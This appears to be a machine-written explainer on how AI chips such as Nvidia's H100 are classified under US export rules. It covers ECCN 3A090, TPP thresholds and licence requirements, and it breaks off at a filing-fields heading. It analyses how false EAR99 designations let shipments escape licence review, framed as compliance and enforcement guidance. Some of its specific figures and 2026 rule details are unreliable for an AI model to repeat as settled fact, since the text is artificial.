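# Misclassifying Controlled AI Chips as EAR99 to Avoid US Export Licences

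## What EAR99 is and why exporters classify their own goods

The United States requires a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China. Whether a shipment needs one depends first on its classification, a short code for the type of product, which the exporter usually chooses. Goods on no control list are classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence. An exporter who classifies a controlled chip as EAR99, by mistake or on purpose, ships it under the rules for those goods.

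EAR99 takes its name from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The regulations are in parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (15 CFR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

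### What the regulations reach

A product is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) if BIS has jurisdiction over it. Under 15 CFR 734.3, that jurisdiction covers everything located in the United States, including goods in transit, and everything of US origin wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value (for most goods 10 or 25 per cent, depending on the destination), and certain goods that foreign factories produce with American technology or software. This last provision matters for AI chips because factories outside the United States make many of them. The main exclusions are goods that another agency controls exclusively, such as weapons under the State Department, and published matter such as printed books.

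A desk lamp in Ohio is therefore subject to the EAR, but that alone does not mean exporting it requires a licence. A licence is needed only if another part of the regulations requires one, and for most products the place to check is the control list.

### Reading an entry on the control list

The Commerce Control List (the "control list") is in a supplement to 15 CFR part 774. It lists the goods, software and technology that are under specific BIS controls. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the main entry for AI chips is 3A090. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, 15 CFR part 738, explains what the characters mean.

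In 3A090, the 3 is the category. There are ten categories, numbered from 0 to 9; category 3 is electronics, 4 is computers, and 5 is telecommunications and information security. The A is the product group, which covers equipment, assemblies and components. The other groups are production and test equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). The digits 090 identify the entry within group A and roughly indicate why BIS controls it. In BIS's table, numbers from 000 to 099 stand for national security, but the text of 3A090 in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives two other reasons for control, regional stability and anti-terrorism. An exporter therefore has to read the entry to find out why an item is controlled.

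An entry has four parts: a heading, the licence requirements, the licence exceptions and the list of items. The heading of 3A090 is only "Integrated circuits as follows", so the list of items determines which circuits the entry covers. Paragraphs .a and .b of the list cover processors above certain computing speeds, and some of these processors are also judged by speed relative to the chip's size. A note to the entry names the kinds of chip that can qualify, including graphics processing units, neural processors and custom-built circuits.

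### The hardware, and why it came under control

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many calculations at once. Manufacturers first sold GPUs for drawing images, but the same ability suits the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Large AI systems need many GPUs working together, so manufacturers mount them in groups, typically of eight, on a circuit board called a baseboard. A server is the complete computer built around the baseboard, including ordinary processors that run the operating system.

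The code can change when a chip is built into larger equipment. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), written by a BIS special agent for a smuggling case in Houston, lists the ECCNs of products from Nvidia, the American company whose GPUs dominate AI work. One version of its A100 GPU falls under 3A090.a. The newer H100 and H200 GPUs, and the baseboards, fall under 4A090.a, the entry for computers, assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips. Servers made by Supermicro with A100 baseboards fall under 5A002.z. 5A002 is an information security entry, which can include servers because they encrypt data, and the ".z" marks versions that contain a controlled AI chip.

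None of these entries existed before 7 October 2022, when BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October. It created 3A090 and 4A090 and required a licence to export such chips and computers to China, and BIS told applicants to expect a refusal in most cases. BIS said it acted because China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to track its own citizens. BIS also argued that China's merging of civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which goods serve a military purpose, which is a reason to control chips by their capability as well as by their stated buyer. BIS published a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on 25 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. According to O'Neill, Nvidia had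 by then developed GPUs specifically for China in response to the first rule, and the second rule covered them. The second rule also simplified the calculations in 3A090, added the .z paragraphs to nine other ECCNs, and extended the licence requirement to more countries.

A correct classification can go out of date even if the product doesn't change. A GPU designed for the Chinese market could be outside 3A090 on 16 November 2023 and inside it the next day. BIS's introductory guide therefore advises companies to review their codes periodically.

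### EAR99 as what is left over

Section 734.3 defines EAR99 as the designation for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list, so an exporter can reach it only by elimination. A supplement to BIS's *Part 774* sets the order of review. The exporter first checks the State Department's list of munitions, which is outside the EAR. If the product is not there, the exporter works through the control list, and the product is EAR99 only if no entry in any category describes it. When a listed product is wrongly designated EAR99, the exporter has missed or ignored an entry that describes it.

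EAR99 goods are still subject to export controls, although people often take the label to mean "uncontrolled". According to BIS's guidance page *Classify your item*, they need no licence "in most situations", but they may need one because of the destination, the user or the use. Examples include exports to embargoed countries and to parties on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations to which exports need special permission. The list includes Chinese organisations that BIS linked to supercomputers it believed were serving nuclear weapons work, and a sale to such a buyer can need a licence even if the goods are ordinary.

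Whether a product on the control list needs a licence depends on where it is going. For most entries, the exporter looks up the reasons for control in the Country Chart, a table with countries down the side and reasons across the top. An X means that a licence is required. BIS gives the example of an invented product worth $10,000, controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, on its way to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad under the first reason and none under the second. One X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments is limited to $5,000 for this entry, but another one might apply. If there had been no X under either reason, the exporter could have declared "no licence required" (NLR), provided that none of the general prohibitions on users, uses and destinations applied.

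In October 2022 BIS also created a lightly controlled entry, 3A991.p, for less powerful processors. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists a speed of 8 trillion operations a second as one of its thresholds. BIS controls these chips for anti-terrorism reasons only, which under the 2022 rule meant that exporters needed a licence for Iran, Syria and North Korea but could ship to most other places as NLR. NLR on a declaration therefore does not show that the goods are EAR99. Nor is a fast chip that falls short of 3A090 necessarily EAR99, since 3A991.p may well cover it. An EAR99 label on a modern data-centre processor deserves suspicion whatever the destination.

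### Who decides

Exporters usually classify their own goods. BIS offers three ways to find a code: ask the manufacturer, work it out from the control list, or ask BIS for an official ruling. Asking the manufacturer is simplest for a reseller, and BIS keeps a table of companies that have volunteered their classifications. Working it out from the list, known as self-classification, requires a technical understanding of the product and some familiarity with the list.

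Asking BIS for a classification is optional for most goods. Under 15 CFR 748.3 an exporter "may ask" for one, and each request can normally cover no more than six items. The exporter must attach specifications detailed enough for BIS to judge, and must either propose a classification and explain it or explain why it could not reach one. BIS replies with an ECCN, down to the subparagraph if necessary, or with EAR99, and gives the ruling a tracking number. Exporters of some encryption products, however, must submit a request before they can use a particular licence exception.

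For nearly everything else, the government sees the exporter's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. The exporter reports that conclusion as a code in the export filing, an electronic declaration made before shipment. O'Neill explains that exporters must file for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for cheaper goods only if they need a licence. The ECCN is separate from the tariff number that customs authorities use for duties and trade statistics. BIS calls the two "entirely unrelated", so a correct tariff number is not evidence of a correct ECCN.

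### Why the system relies on exporters, and where it is weak

The main argument for self-classification is the number of items involved. In its 2023 rule, BIS reported that one commenter on the October 2022 rule put the number of components, other goods, software and technology it affected in the tens of millions. The commenter was complaining about cost and had no reason to underestimate, but if the figure was ten million, exporters would have to submit about 1.7 million classification requests at six items each. By comparison, BIS expected its January 2025 chip rule to bring in 375 more licence applications a year. BIS estimates that the form, which is also used for licence applications, takes 29.4 minutes to complete, so exporters would spend some 800,000 hours filling it in before officials reviewed any requests. An export filing, by contrast, takes an estimated three minutes.

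Self-classification also makes sense because a chip's classification depends on its design, and the designer has the datasheet. An official who reviewed every product would mostly be checking numbers that the company had supplied. This argument is good for Nvidia but much weaker for a trading company that has just bought the GPUs. Even honest companies may struggle to classify chips correctly. Another commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but later simplified 3A090.

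The system relies on later checks instead of prior review. Exporters must keep their records for five years, and a knowingly false export filing is a federal crime. These checks deter companies that expect to be around for an audit, but are less effective against a company set up to move a few shipments.

The weakness is that BIS and the agencies that advise it examine the buyer and the intended use when somebody applies for a licence, and a false EAR99 designation removes the reason to apply. The shipment therefore avoids that review. Officials can still stop it at the port or investigate later, but they first have to notice it among truthful filings that look just like it. In the Houston case, O'Neill alleges that the export paperwork described Nvidia GPUs as "adapters", "adapter modules" and "contactor controllers", none of which would make an inspector think of AI.

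*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds a similar gap after chips are sold. The chip controls depend on somebody being able to verify who is using a chip and detect its diversion through other countries, but they provide no means of doing either. Classification has the same problem before the goods are shipped.

BIS has reversed the burden of proof at one point in the supply chain. In January 2025, it added a note to 3A090 requiring factories that fabricate or package certain advanced chips to presume that the chips fall under 3A090.a. To rebut the presumption, a factory needs either performance figures from a chip designer that meets BIS's conditions, or a transistor count below a set limit, attested by the factory or an approved packaging company. The presumption applies only to those factories and packaging companies, so a reseller who buys finished GPUs in the United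 States and ships them abroad still chooses the classification code.

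## How to classify an AI chip, with worked examples

To find the right code for a GPU, a reseller needs the manufacturer's datasheet and a calculator. The first tests cover the chip's speed, its speed relative to its size and, for slower chips, whether it is designed or marketed for data centres. The reseller then checks what the chip is part of, since a bare processor, a circuit board and a server can have different codes.

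The thresholds below come from the version of 3A090 that BIS published in February 2025. The entries for computers and servers come from eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's continuously updated online copy, as of August 2026. BIS has since revised the rules around these entries. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review licence applications for certain semiconductors, but it didn't change the control list. A larger rule on 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amended the list. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds licence requirements for some data centres and countries, gives chip factories fewer ways to rebut the presumption that their chips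 fall under 3A090.a, and repeals a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. None of these changes affects the speed thresholds. Readers of the November rule will see "Super Intelligence" or "SI", which BIS now uses instead of "AI" following an executive order.

### Speed: total processing performance

Most of the work of training or running an AI model is one small step repeated an enormous number of times: multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate and write it D = A × B + C. Total processing performance (TPP) combines the number of these steps a chip can do in a second with the length of the numbers it handles:

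TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions a second. The formula doubles this rate because chipmakers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Datasheets give speeds in TOPS (trillions of operations a second), or in TFLOPS for "floating-point" numbers, which can have fractional parts. These figures usually include the doubling. When they do, the exporter can multiply the datasheet figure by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies.

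The TPP formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Many GPUs do 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, so whether a chip exceeded a limit in plain operations per second could depend on which figure the exporter picked. In BIS's example, 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

Technical notes to 3A090 settle most of the remaining choices. If a chip's TPP differs from one bit length to another, the highest value counts. The exporter must use the chip's maximum theoretical speed, which BIS assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer advertises, even if a particular buyer runs the chip more slowly. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. Some chips can process "sparse" data faster by skipping multiplications by zero, but only their ordinary "dense" speed counts.

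The rule on sparsity matters because advertisements tend to quote the sparse speed, which on recent Nvidia GPUs is double the dense speed. For example, Nvidia advertises 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits for the H100, and the correct input is half of that. Anyone who forgets to halve it will overstate the TPP and may apply for a licence they don't need.

The opposite mistake, understating the TPP, is also easy to make and has worse consequences. Datasheets list a 32-bit speed for general-purpose arithmetic, often near the top. For the A100 this is 19.5 TFLOPS, which would give a TPP of 19.5 × 32 = 624, far below any threshold in 3A090. The correct calculation uses the speed of the GPU's tensor cores, which Nvidia built for AI arithmetic, and gives a TPP eight times as high.

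### Size: performance density and the thresholds

Performance density is TPP divided by "applicable die area". A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and one package can hold several. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing. Memory dies do not count. Because BIS limits density as well as speed, it can control small chips with modest individual performance that a data centre could install in large numbers.

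Paragraphs .a and .b of 3A090 combine the two measures as follows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

A note to the entry excludes products from both paragraphs if they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. A chip's intended market can therefore affect its code only if its TPP is below 4,800.

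Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. It does not cover memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing, so the exporter of an H100 does not have to classify the chip's memory separately.

### Six chips worked through

The table below applies the formulas to five Nvidia GPUs and one very simple processor. The speeds are the manufacturers' peak dense figures at 8 bits, except in the last row, where the speed is an upper estimate. The final column gives the entry for the chip alone.

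| Chip | TOPS at 8 bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | For data centres? | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | yes | 3A090.a |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | yes | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | no | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 D | 588.5 | 4,708 | 608.5 | 7.7 | no | 3A991.p |
| L4 | 242.5 | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.6 | yes | 3A090.a |
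| ATmega328P | 0.00004 | 0.0003 | none applicable | n/a | no | EAR99 |

The **H100** has more than three times the TPP it needs to fall under 3A090.a. Its 16-bit speed, about 989 TFLOPS, gives the same answer, which is a useful check that no sparse figure has been used. The H200 has the same processor with more memory, so its TPP is the same. The November 2026 rule applies TPP to whole data centres. Morrison Foerster explain that the new control on remote access applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, to companies from China and certain other countries.

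The **A100** exceeds the speed threshold by 4 per cent and the density threshold by 2 per cent. BIS seems to have set both thresholds just below the A100's figures. Either test alone would put the A100 in 3A090.a.

The note about data centres does not exempt the **RTX 4090**, even though it is a graphics card for gamers, because its TPP is over 4,800. On this measure the 4090 is slightly faster than the A100, which cost many times as much. But the 4090 has far less memory, which makes it less useful for large AI models.

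Nvidia made the **RTX 4090 D** for China after the 2023 rule. It uses the same die as the 4090 with fewer processing cores switched on (14,592 against 16,384), and its TPP is 2 per cent below 4,800. Its performance density is well above 5.92, so it would fall under 3A090.a.2 on the numbers alone. It stays out of 3A090 only because Nvidia designed it for gamers and does not market it for data centres.

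The same note has the opposite result for the **L4**, a small, low-power data-centre card with the same type of die as the RTX 4070 Ti gaming card. The L4 is in 3A090.a and the 4070 Ti is not, even though the 4070 Ti is faster, with a TPP of about 2,560 against 1,940. An exporter who compared only their speeds would therefore misclassify them.

The **ATmega328P** is an 8-bit microcontroller, a small computer on a chip, best known from the Arduino Uno hobby board. Its maximum clock speed is 20 MHz. Even if it completed one multiply-accumulate every clock cycle, which it can't, its TPP would be about 0.0003. That rules out 3A090, but the exporter still has to check the other entries before classifying it as EAR99. The most likely match is 3A991.a, which covers microprocessors and microcontrollers with any one of three features: a clock speed above 25 MHz, a 32-bit arithmetic unit with a speed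 of at least 5 billion floating-point operations a second, or fast external links for connecting processors in parallel. The ATmega328P has none of these features, and it is EAR99.

The clock-speed threshold in 3A991.a is low enough that the STM32F103, a common 32-bit microcontroller that runs at 72 MHz and costs a few dollars, is on the control list. Declaring an AI GPU as EAR99 therefore puts it in a less restricted category than a part found in toys and thermostats.

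### Boards, servers and the ".z" paragraphs

3A090 covers integrated circuits, but most exporters ship larger products that contain them. Entry 4A090.a covers computers, "electronic assemblies" and components that contain integrated circuits, "any of which" meets the limits in 3A090.a, so one qualifying chip is enough. 4A090.b does the same for 3A090.b. The processor of an RTX 4090 is in 3A090.a, and the finished card, with its circuit board, memory and fans, is in 4A090.a.

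The classifications O'Neill swore to in the Houston case follow this pattern, except for the A100 in Nvidia's SXM4 format. O'Neill puts it in 3A090.a, as though it were a bare chip. But an SXM4 A100 is also a module, with the processor mounted on a small board, and the wording of 4A090 seems to fit it better. Tyler Fox, the BIS agent who swore the complaint against another defendant in the case, gives an identical list, so Fox's affidavit is not much of an independent check.

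The choice between 3A090.a and 4A090.a makes little practical difference. The two codes carry the same reasons for control and, according to both agents, require a licence for China under the same paragraph of the regulations. An exporter who confused them would still know to apply for a licence.

Servers are more complicated because they can also fall under 5A002, the information security entry. Among other things, it covers computers that can encrypt data with a key longer than 56 bits, which modern encryption easily exceeds. The entry has many exceptions but still covers plenty of servers. An exporter might therefore classify a server by its encryption without considering the GPUs inside.

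The 2022 rule dealt with this through a catch-all for any other item on the control list that matched the performance of 3A090 or 4A090, but exporters had to remember that it existed. In 2023, BIS replaced the catch-all with ".z" paragraphs in seven hardware entries and two software entries, so the chip control now appears in the entry the exporter is already reading. For example, paragraph 5A002.z.1.a covers products that meet both the ordinary encryption description in 5A002.a and the performance limits in 3A090.a or 4A090.a.

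The Supermicro servers in the Houston affidavits fall under 5A002.z because they contain A100 baseboards. The same kind of server with an ordinary processor board instead of the GPUs could fall under 5A002.a, or under no encryption entry if one of the exceptions applied. The exporter has to know which components the server contains, because its model number may not be enough to classify it.

Entry 5A992.c covers mass-market encryption products, which ordinary customers can buy, and BIS controls them for anti-terrorism reasons only. If such a product contains a chip that meets 3A090.a, it moves to 5A992.z.1, which adds regional stability as a reason for control. BIS applies that same reason to the chip.

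If the data-centre note excludes a chip from 3A090, that chip cannot bring a computer containing it into 4A090 or a ".z" paragraph. Those entries cover a gaming PC with an RTX 4090, for example, but not one with an RTX 4090 D.

### Chips below the thresholds

If a GPU is not in 3A090, the next entry to check is 3A991.p, the lightly controlled one for less powerful processors. A chip falls under 3A991.p if it meets the threshold of 8 TOPS. According to *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, a guide from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, a chip also qualifies if it can exchange at least 150 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting volatile memory. BIS made a conforming change to the paragraph in 2023. In August 2026 the control list still had a companion entry, 4A994.l, for computers, assemblies and components that contain a 3A991.p chip.

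Eight TOPS was a low limit even in 2022, since Apple had advertised 11 TOPS for the AI circuits in its 2020 iPhone processor. The RTX 4090 D's 588.5 TOPS is more than 70 times the limit, so the chip belongs in 3A991.p and the card in 4A994.l. Slower computers may still fall under 4A994 through another of its paragraphs, whose threshold is 0.0128 trillion weighted operations a second.

Data-centre chips can fall below the 3A090 thresholds too. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with a reported speed of 296 TOPS at 8 bits and a die the size of the H100's. That gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 in 3A090.b.1, and a performance density of 2.9, under the 3.2 in 3A090.b.2. But its speed is 37 times the threshold in 3A991.p, so that entry still covers it. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China anyway. The government can impose such a requirement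 on a particular product without changing the product's classification code.

How much a false EAR99 designation matters therefore depends on the chip. If the correct entry is 4A994.l, as for the 4090 D, the exporter has filed the wrong code, but for many destinations the shipment would not have needed a licence under either code. If the correct entry is 4A090.a, the wrong code makes a shipment that needs a licence appear not to need one.

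### The "gaming card" defence

An exporter accused of misclassifying GPUs might say that they were only consumer graphics cards. This defence sounds reasonable because gaming cards and data-centre cards can share the same silicon, and the data-centre note makes the intended market a legal test. Most gaming cards are also outside 3A090.

The defence fails for the RTX 4090 because, at a TPP of 5,285, the chip's market no longer affects its classification. The market may still affect whether the exporter needs a licence. The February 2025 text allows two licence exceptions, NAC and ACA, for chips in 3A090.a that have a TPP of 4,800 or more and are not for data centres. But an exporter has to classify the chip under 3A090.a to use either exception, so someone who wrote EAR99 on the export filing cannot have been relying on them.

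The defence is untrue for an H100. The H100 has no socket for a monitor, and the SXM version does not fit in a desktop computer because it plugs into a baseboard made for servers. Nvidia sells and prices the H100 for data centres.

A genuine gaming card with a TPP below 4,800 is normally classified under 4A994.l. If an exporter's defence that a product is a "consumer graphics card" is true, it may explain why they did not declare 3A090 or 4A090, but it doesn't explain why they declared EAR99.

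### Where there is real doubt

Some products are so hard to classify that an honest exporter can get them wrong. Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every computer, are a good example, because newer ones also have circuits for AI. *A Growing Yard*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that manufacturers seldom report TOPS for CPUs and recommends that BIS explain how to calculate the figure. Without a published number, two competent engineers could make different assumptions and arrive at different codes.

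The instruction to add up a chip's processing units is also open to interpretation. The usual calculation for the RTX 4090 D counts only the tensor cores. The card also has general-purpose cores capable of 73.5 TFLOPS at 32 bits, which on their own have a TPP of about 2,350. Adding this to the tensor cores' TPP would give roughly 7,060 and put the card in 3A090.a. Nvidia said at the launch that it had consulted the US government while developing the card, so the usual calculation is probably the accepted one, but someone working only from the text of the note could reasonably be unsure.

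The note doesn't specify whose marketing determines whether a chip is marketed for data centres. The manufacturer's website and datasheets are the obvious evidence, but a wholesaler might advertise gaming cards by the rack to companies that train AI models. It is unclear whether that changes the classification of a card that Nvidia sells only to gamers, though it would make it harder for the wholesaler to argue later that the cards were for games.

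Under a note to entry 4A994, a computer that is essential to other equipment, but is not its principal element, takes that equipment's classification. Entry 5A002 has a similar rule for encryption, which BIS illustrates with an exercise bike that has a built-in web browser. Entry 4A090 has no equivalent note, so the exporter of a medical scanner containing a controlled GPU could reasonably ask a lawyer or BIS whether the scanner's own classification applies.

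Modified products are usually easier than they look:

- Removing a GPU from its card moves it from 4A090.a to 3A090.a, with the same licence requirement for China.
- A new cooler or case changes nothing, and neither does a new label, since the codes depend on technical characteristics.
- A manufacturer that permanently disables part of a chip, as Nvidia did with the 4090 D, has made a product with a lower peak speed and has to calculate its TPP afresh.
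- A reseller who turns down the clock speed in software is in a much weaker position, because TPP is based on the theoretical maximum and BIS looks to the figure that the manufacturer advertises.

These doubts are all about neighbouring entries on the control list. People can disagree over whether a module belongs under 3A090.a or 4A090.a, or whether a chip near 4,800 belongs under 3A090.a or 3A991.p. It would be very hard to classify either one as EAR99 by an honest mistake.

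An exporter who makes the error described earlier and uses the H100's general-purpose 32-bit speed of 67 TFLOPS would get a TPP of 2,144 and a performance density of 2.6, so the chip would appear to fall outside 3A090. But 67 TFLOPS is still far above the 8 TOPS threshold in 3A991.p, so the exporter would end up there. To reach EAR99, they would have to misread the datasheet and also skip 3A991.p, or not do the exercise at all. No calculation would lead an exporter to call a GPU an "adapter", as allegedly happened in the Houston paperwork.

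An exporter who is really unsure how to classify a chip also tends to leave evidence of it, such as a worksheet, an email to the manufacturer or a question to a lawyer. Missing records don't prove deceit, since small companies are often careless, but an exporter who claims to have thought hard about a difficult classification should be able to show some of that work.

### Asking BIS for a ruling

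The surest way to resolve doubt about a classification is a formal classification request under 15 CFR 748.3. To repeat the calculations for an AI chip, BIS needs the peak dense speed at every bit length the chip supports, the area and manufacturing process of each logic die, and evidence of the market the manufacturer designed the chip for. For a board or server, BIS also needs to know which chips are inside and what the product can encrypt. A reseller may not have all this information, but there is rarely any reason to ask BIS about a standard Nvidia GPU, because Nvidia has already classified it.

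BIS bases its ruling on the company's description of the chip. If the company gives a GPU's general-purpose speed but leaves out its tensor cores, it can't safely rely on the ruling when it ships the chip.

Giving BIS a misleading description can also be an offence in itself. BIS alleged that FLIR Systems, a maker of thermal cameras, made inaccurate or incomplete statements to BIS and other US agencies while seeking an EAR99 classification for a newly developed infrared detector. In April 2021 FLIR agreed to pay $307,922 to settle the allegations, so no court tested them.

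The FLIR case concerned detectors, but FLIR had the same incentive as a chip exporter, since an EAR99 ruling would have made its product much easier to sell abroad. FLIR also left more evidence than an exporter who never asks BIS for a ruling, because it had sent the government a written description of the product that investigators could compare with what the company knew.

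## Deciding whether a licence is needed and filing the export declaration

After classifying a chip, an exporter must decide whether the shipment needs a licence, then report that decision to the government in an export filing before the chip can leave the country. Both steps depend on the classification, so an exporter who starts from the wrong code can do everything else correctly and still ship without a legally required licence.

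### The licence decision

The exporter asks where the product is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Any one of the answers can create a licence requirement. If one does, the exporter then looks for a licence exception.

For most products, BIS expects exporters to use the control list together with the Country Chart to determine whether exporting to a destination requires a licence. The chart is not enough for 3A090 and 4A090 items, because the destinations that require a licence are set out in 15 CFR 742.6, the section on regional stability controls.

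An export may need a licence because of who the buyer is, even if the destination alone would not require one. Apart from the Entity List, BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. D:5 is BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. An H100 going to a Chinese company's Frankfurt office therefore needs a licence, while one going to a German company in the same city normally does not.

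The intended use became much more important in November 2026. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not have bought without a licence. The November rule requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

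If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the exporter can look for a licence exception. An exporter who uses an exception certifies to BIS that the shipment meets all of the exception's conditions. The exceptions described earlier for the RTX 4090 do not cover an H100, because Nvidia sells the H100 for data centres.

A false EAR99 designation makes a chip appear exempt from the destination rule in section 742.6 and the new data-centre rule, which apply only to listed items. The exporter then appears to need no licence exception, and only the checks that apply to all EAR99 goods remain.

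### Where an H100 needs a licence in December 2026

The table shows the licence requirements for an H100 and other items in 3A090.a or 4A090.a, assuming neither the buyer nor the use creates a separate requirement.

| Destination | Examples | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Macau and Country Group D:5 (arms embargoes) | China, Russia, Iran | yes |
| Country Groups D:1 and D:4 (national security and missile concerns) | Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | yes, with a few exclusions |
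| The five countries added in November 2026 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Most other countries | Canada, Germany, Japan | no |

The second row excludes countries that BIS also places in groups A:5 or A:6, which consist of close partners. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6.

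The rules differ slightly for the rest of 3A090. eCFR's *Regional stability*, a June 2026 copy of section 742.6, requires a licence to send the slower data-centre chips in 3A090.b to D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the same exclusions. High-bandwidth memory shipped on its own, in 3A090.c, needs a licence only for Macau and D:5.

### How the list of countries changed

In January 2025, BIS published the "AI diffusion rule", which required a licence to export 3A090.a and 4A090.a items to any country. BIS would have presumed approval for close allies. Most other countries would each have had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and BIS would have refused applications once a country had used up its allocation.

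BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but it left the text in place for another 18 months. Anyone who looked up section 742.6 in June 2026 would have read that an H100 needed a licence for Germany, although in practice it did not. A filing from this period that truthfully declared NLR for an H100 going to Germany contradicted the printed regulation but followed BIS's stated policy. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" over whether parts of the rule that repeated older BIS guidance still applied.

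The policy on China, by contrast, loosened. BIS had been refusing most applications since 2022. In December 2025, President Trump said that the government would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and on 15 January 2026 BIS published a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can move data to and from memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000. BIS mentions no change to this policy in its summary of the November rule.

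The January rule made it easier to get a licence for an H200, but the exporter still needs one. Someone who ships H200s to China as EAR99 cannot defend the filing by pointing out that BIS might have approved the sale.

BIS announced the third change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release dated 15 November. It filed the rule for public inspection the next day and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. The new rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, restored the earlier licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended it to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS said had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments already on their way could qualify for a 30-day grace period.

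An exporter who relies on the exemption for US-headquartered companies in the five countries must report to BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system.

### Who files, and when

The Census Bureau and BIS both set rules on filing. The Census Bureau collects the data for trade statistics, and BIS uses it to enforce export controls. BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*, which reproduces 15 CFR part 758 as of October 2025, calls the filing "a statement to the United States Government that the transaction occurred as described". The November rule did not amend part 758.

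The exporter is usually the "U.S. principal party in interest", the person in the United States who benefits most from the sale. That party must decide whether the shipment needs a licence. It can file the export declaration itself or through an agent, typically a freight forwarder, but using an agent does not necessarily relieve the exporter of responsibility. Whoever files must be in the United States at the time.

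Sometimes the foreign buyer arranges the shipment. If the buyer agrees in writing to take responsibility for licensing, BIS treats the buyer's US agent as the exporter. The American seller must supply the correct ECCN on request, or enough technical information for the agent to work it out. The seller must also pass on anything it knows that would affect the licence decision.

Whoever transmits the filing is responsible for its accuracy, unless they can show that they reasonably relied on information from others. A forwarder who received an invoice for "adapters" and had no reason to doubt it may therefore have a defence, but the seller who wrote the invoice does not.

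An exporter must normally file a declaration when goods under a single tariff code are worth more than $2,500. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a single chip exceeds the threshold. Some shipments need a declaration whatever their value, including those that need a licence and anything on the control list going to China, Russia or Venezuela. The Census rules exempt most goods whose final destination is Canada, but not goods passing through Canada to a country for which the exporter would otherwise have to file.

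Exporters normally file the export declaration before the goods leave. The Census Bureau lets some approved companies file up to five days after departure. BIS can refuse this privilege for exports that need a licence or that it controls for more than anti-terrorism reasons, which include 3A090 items.

### The fields that matter

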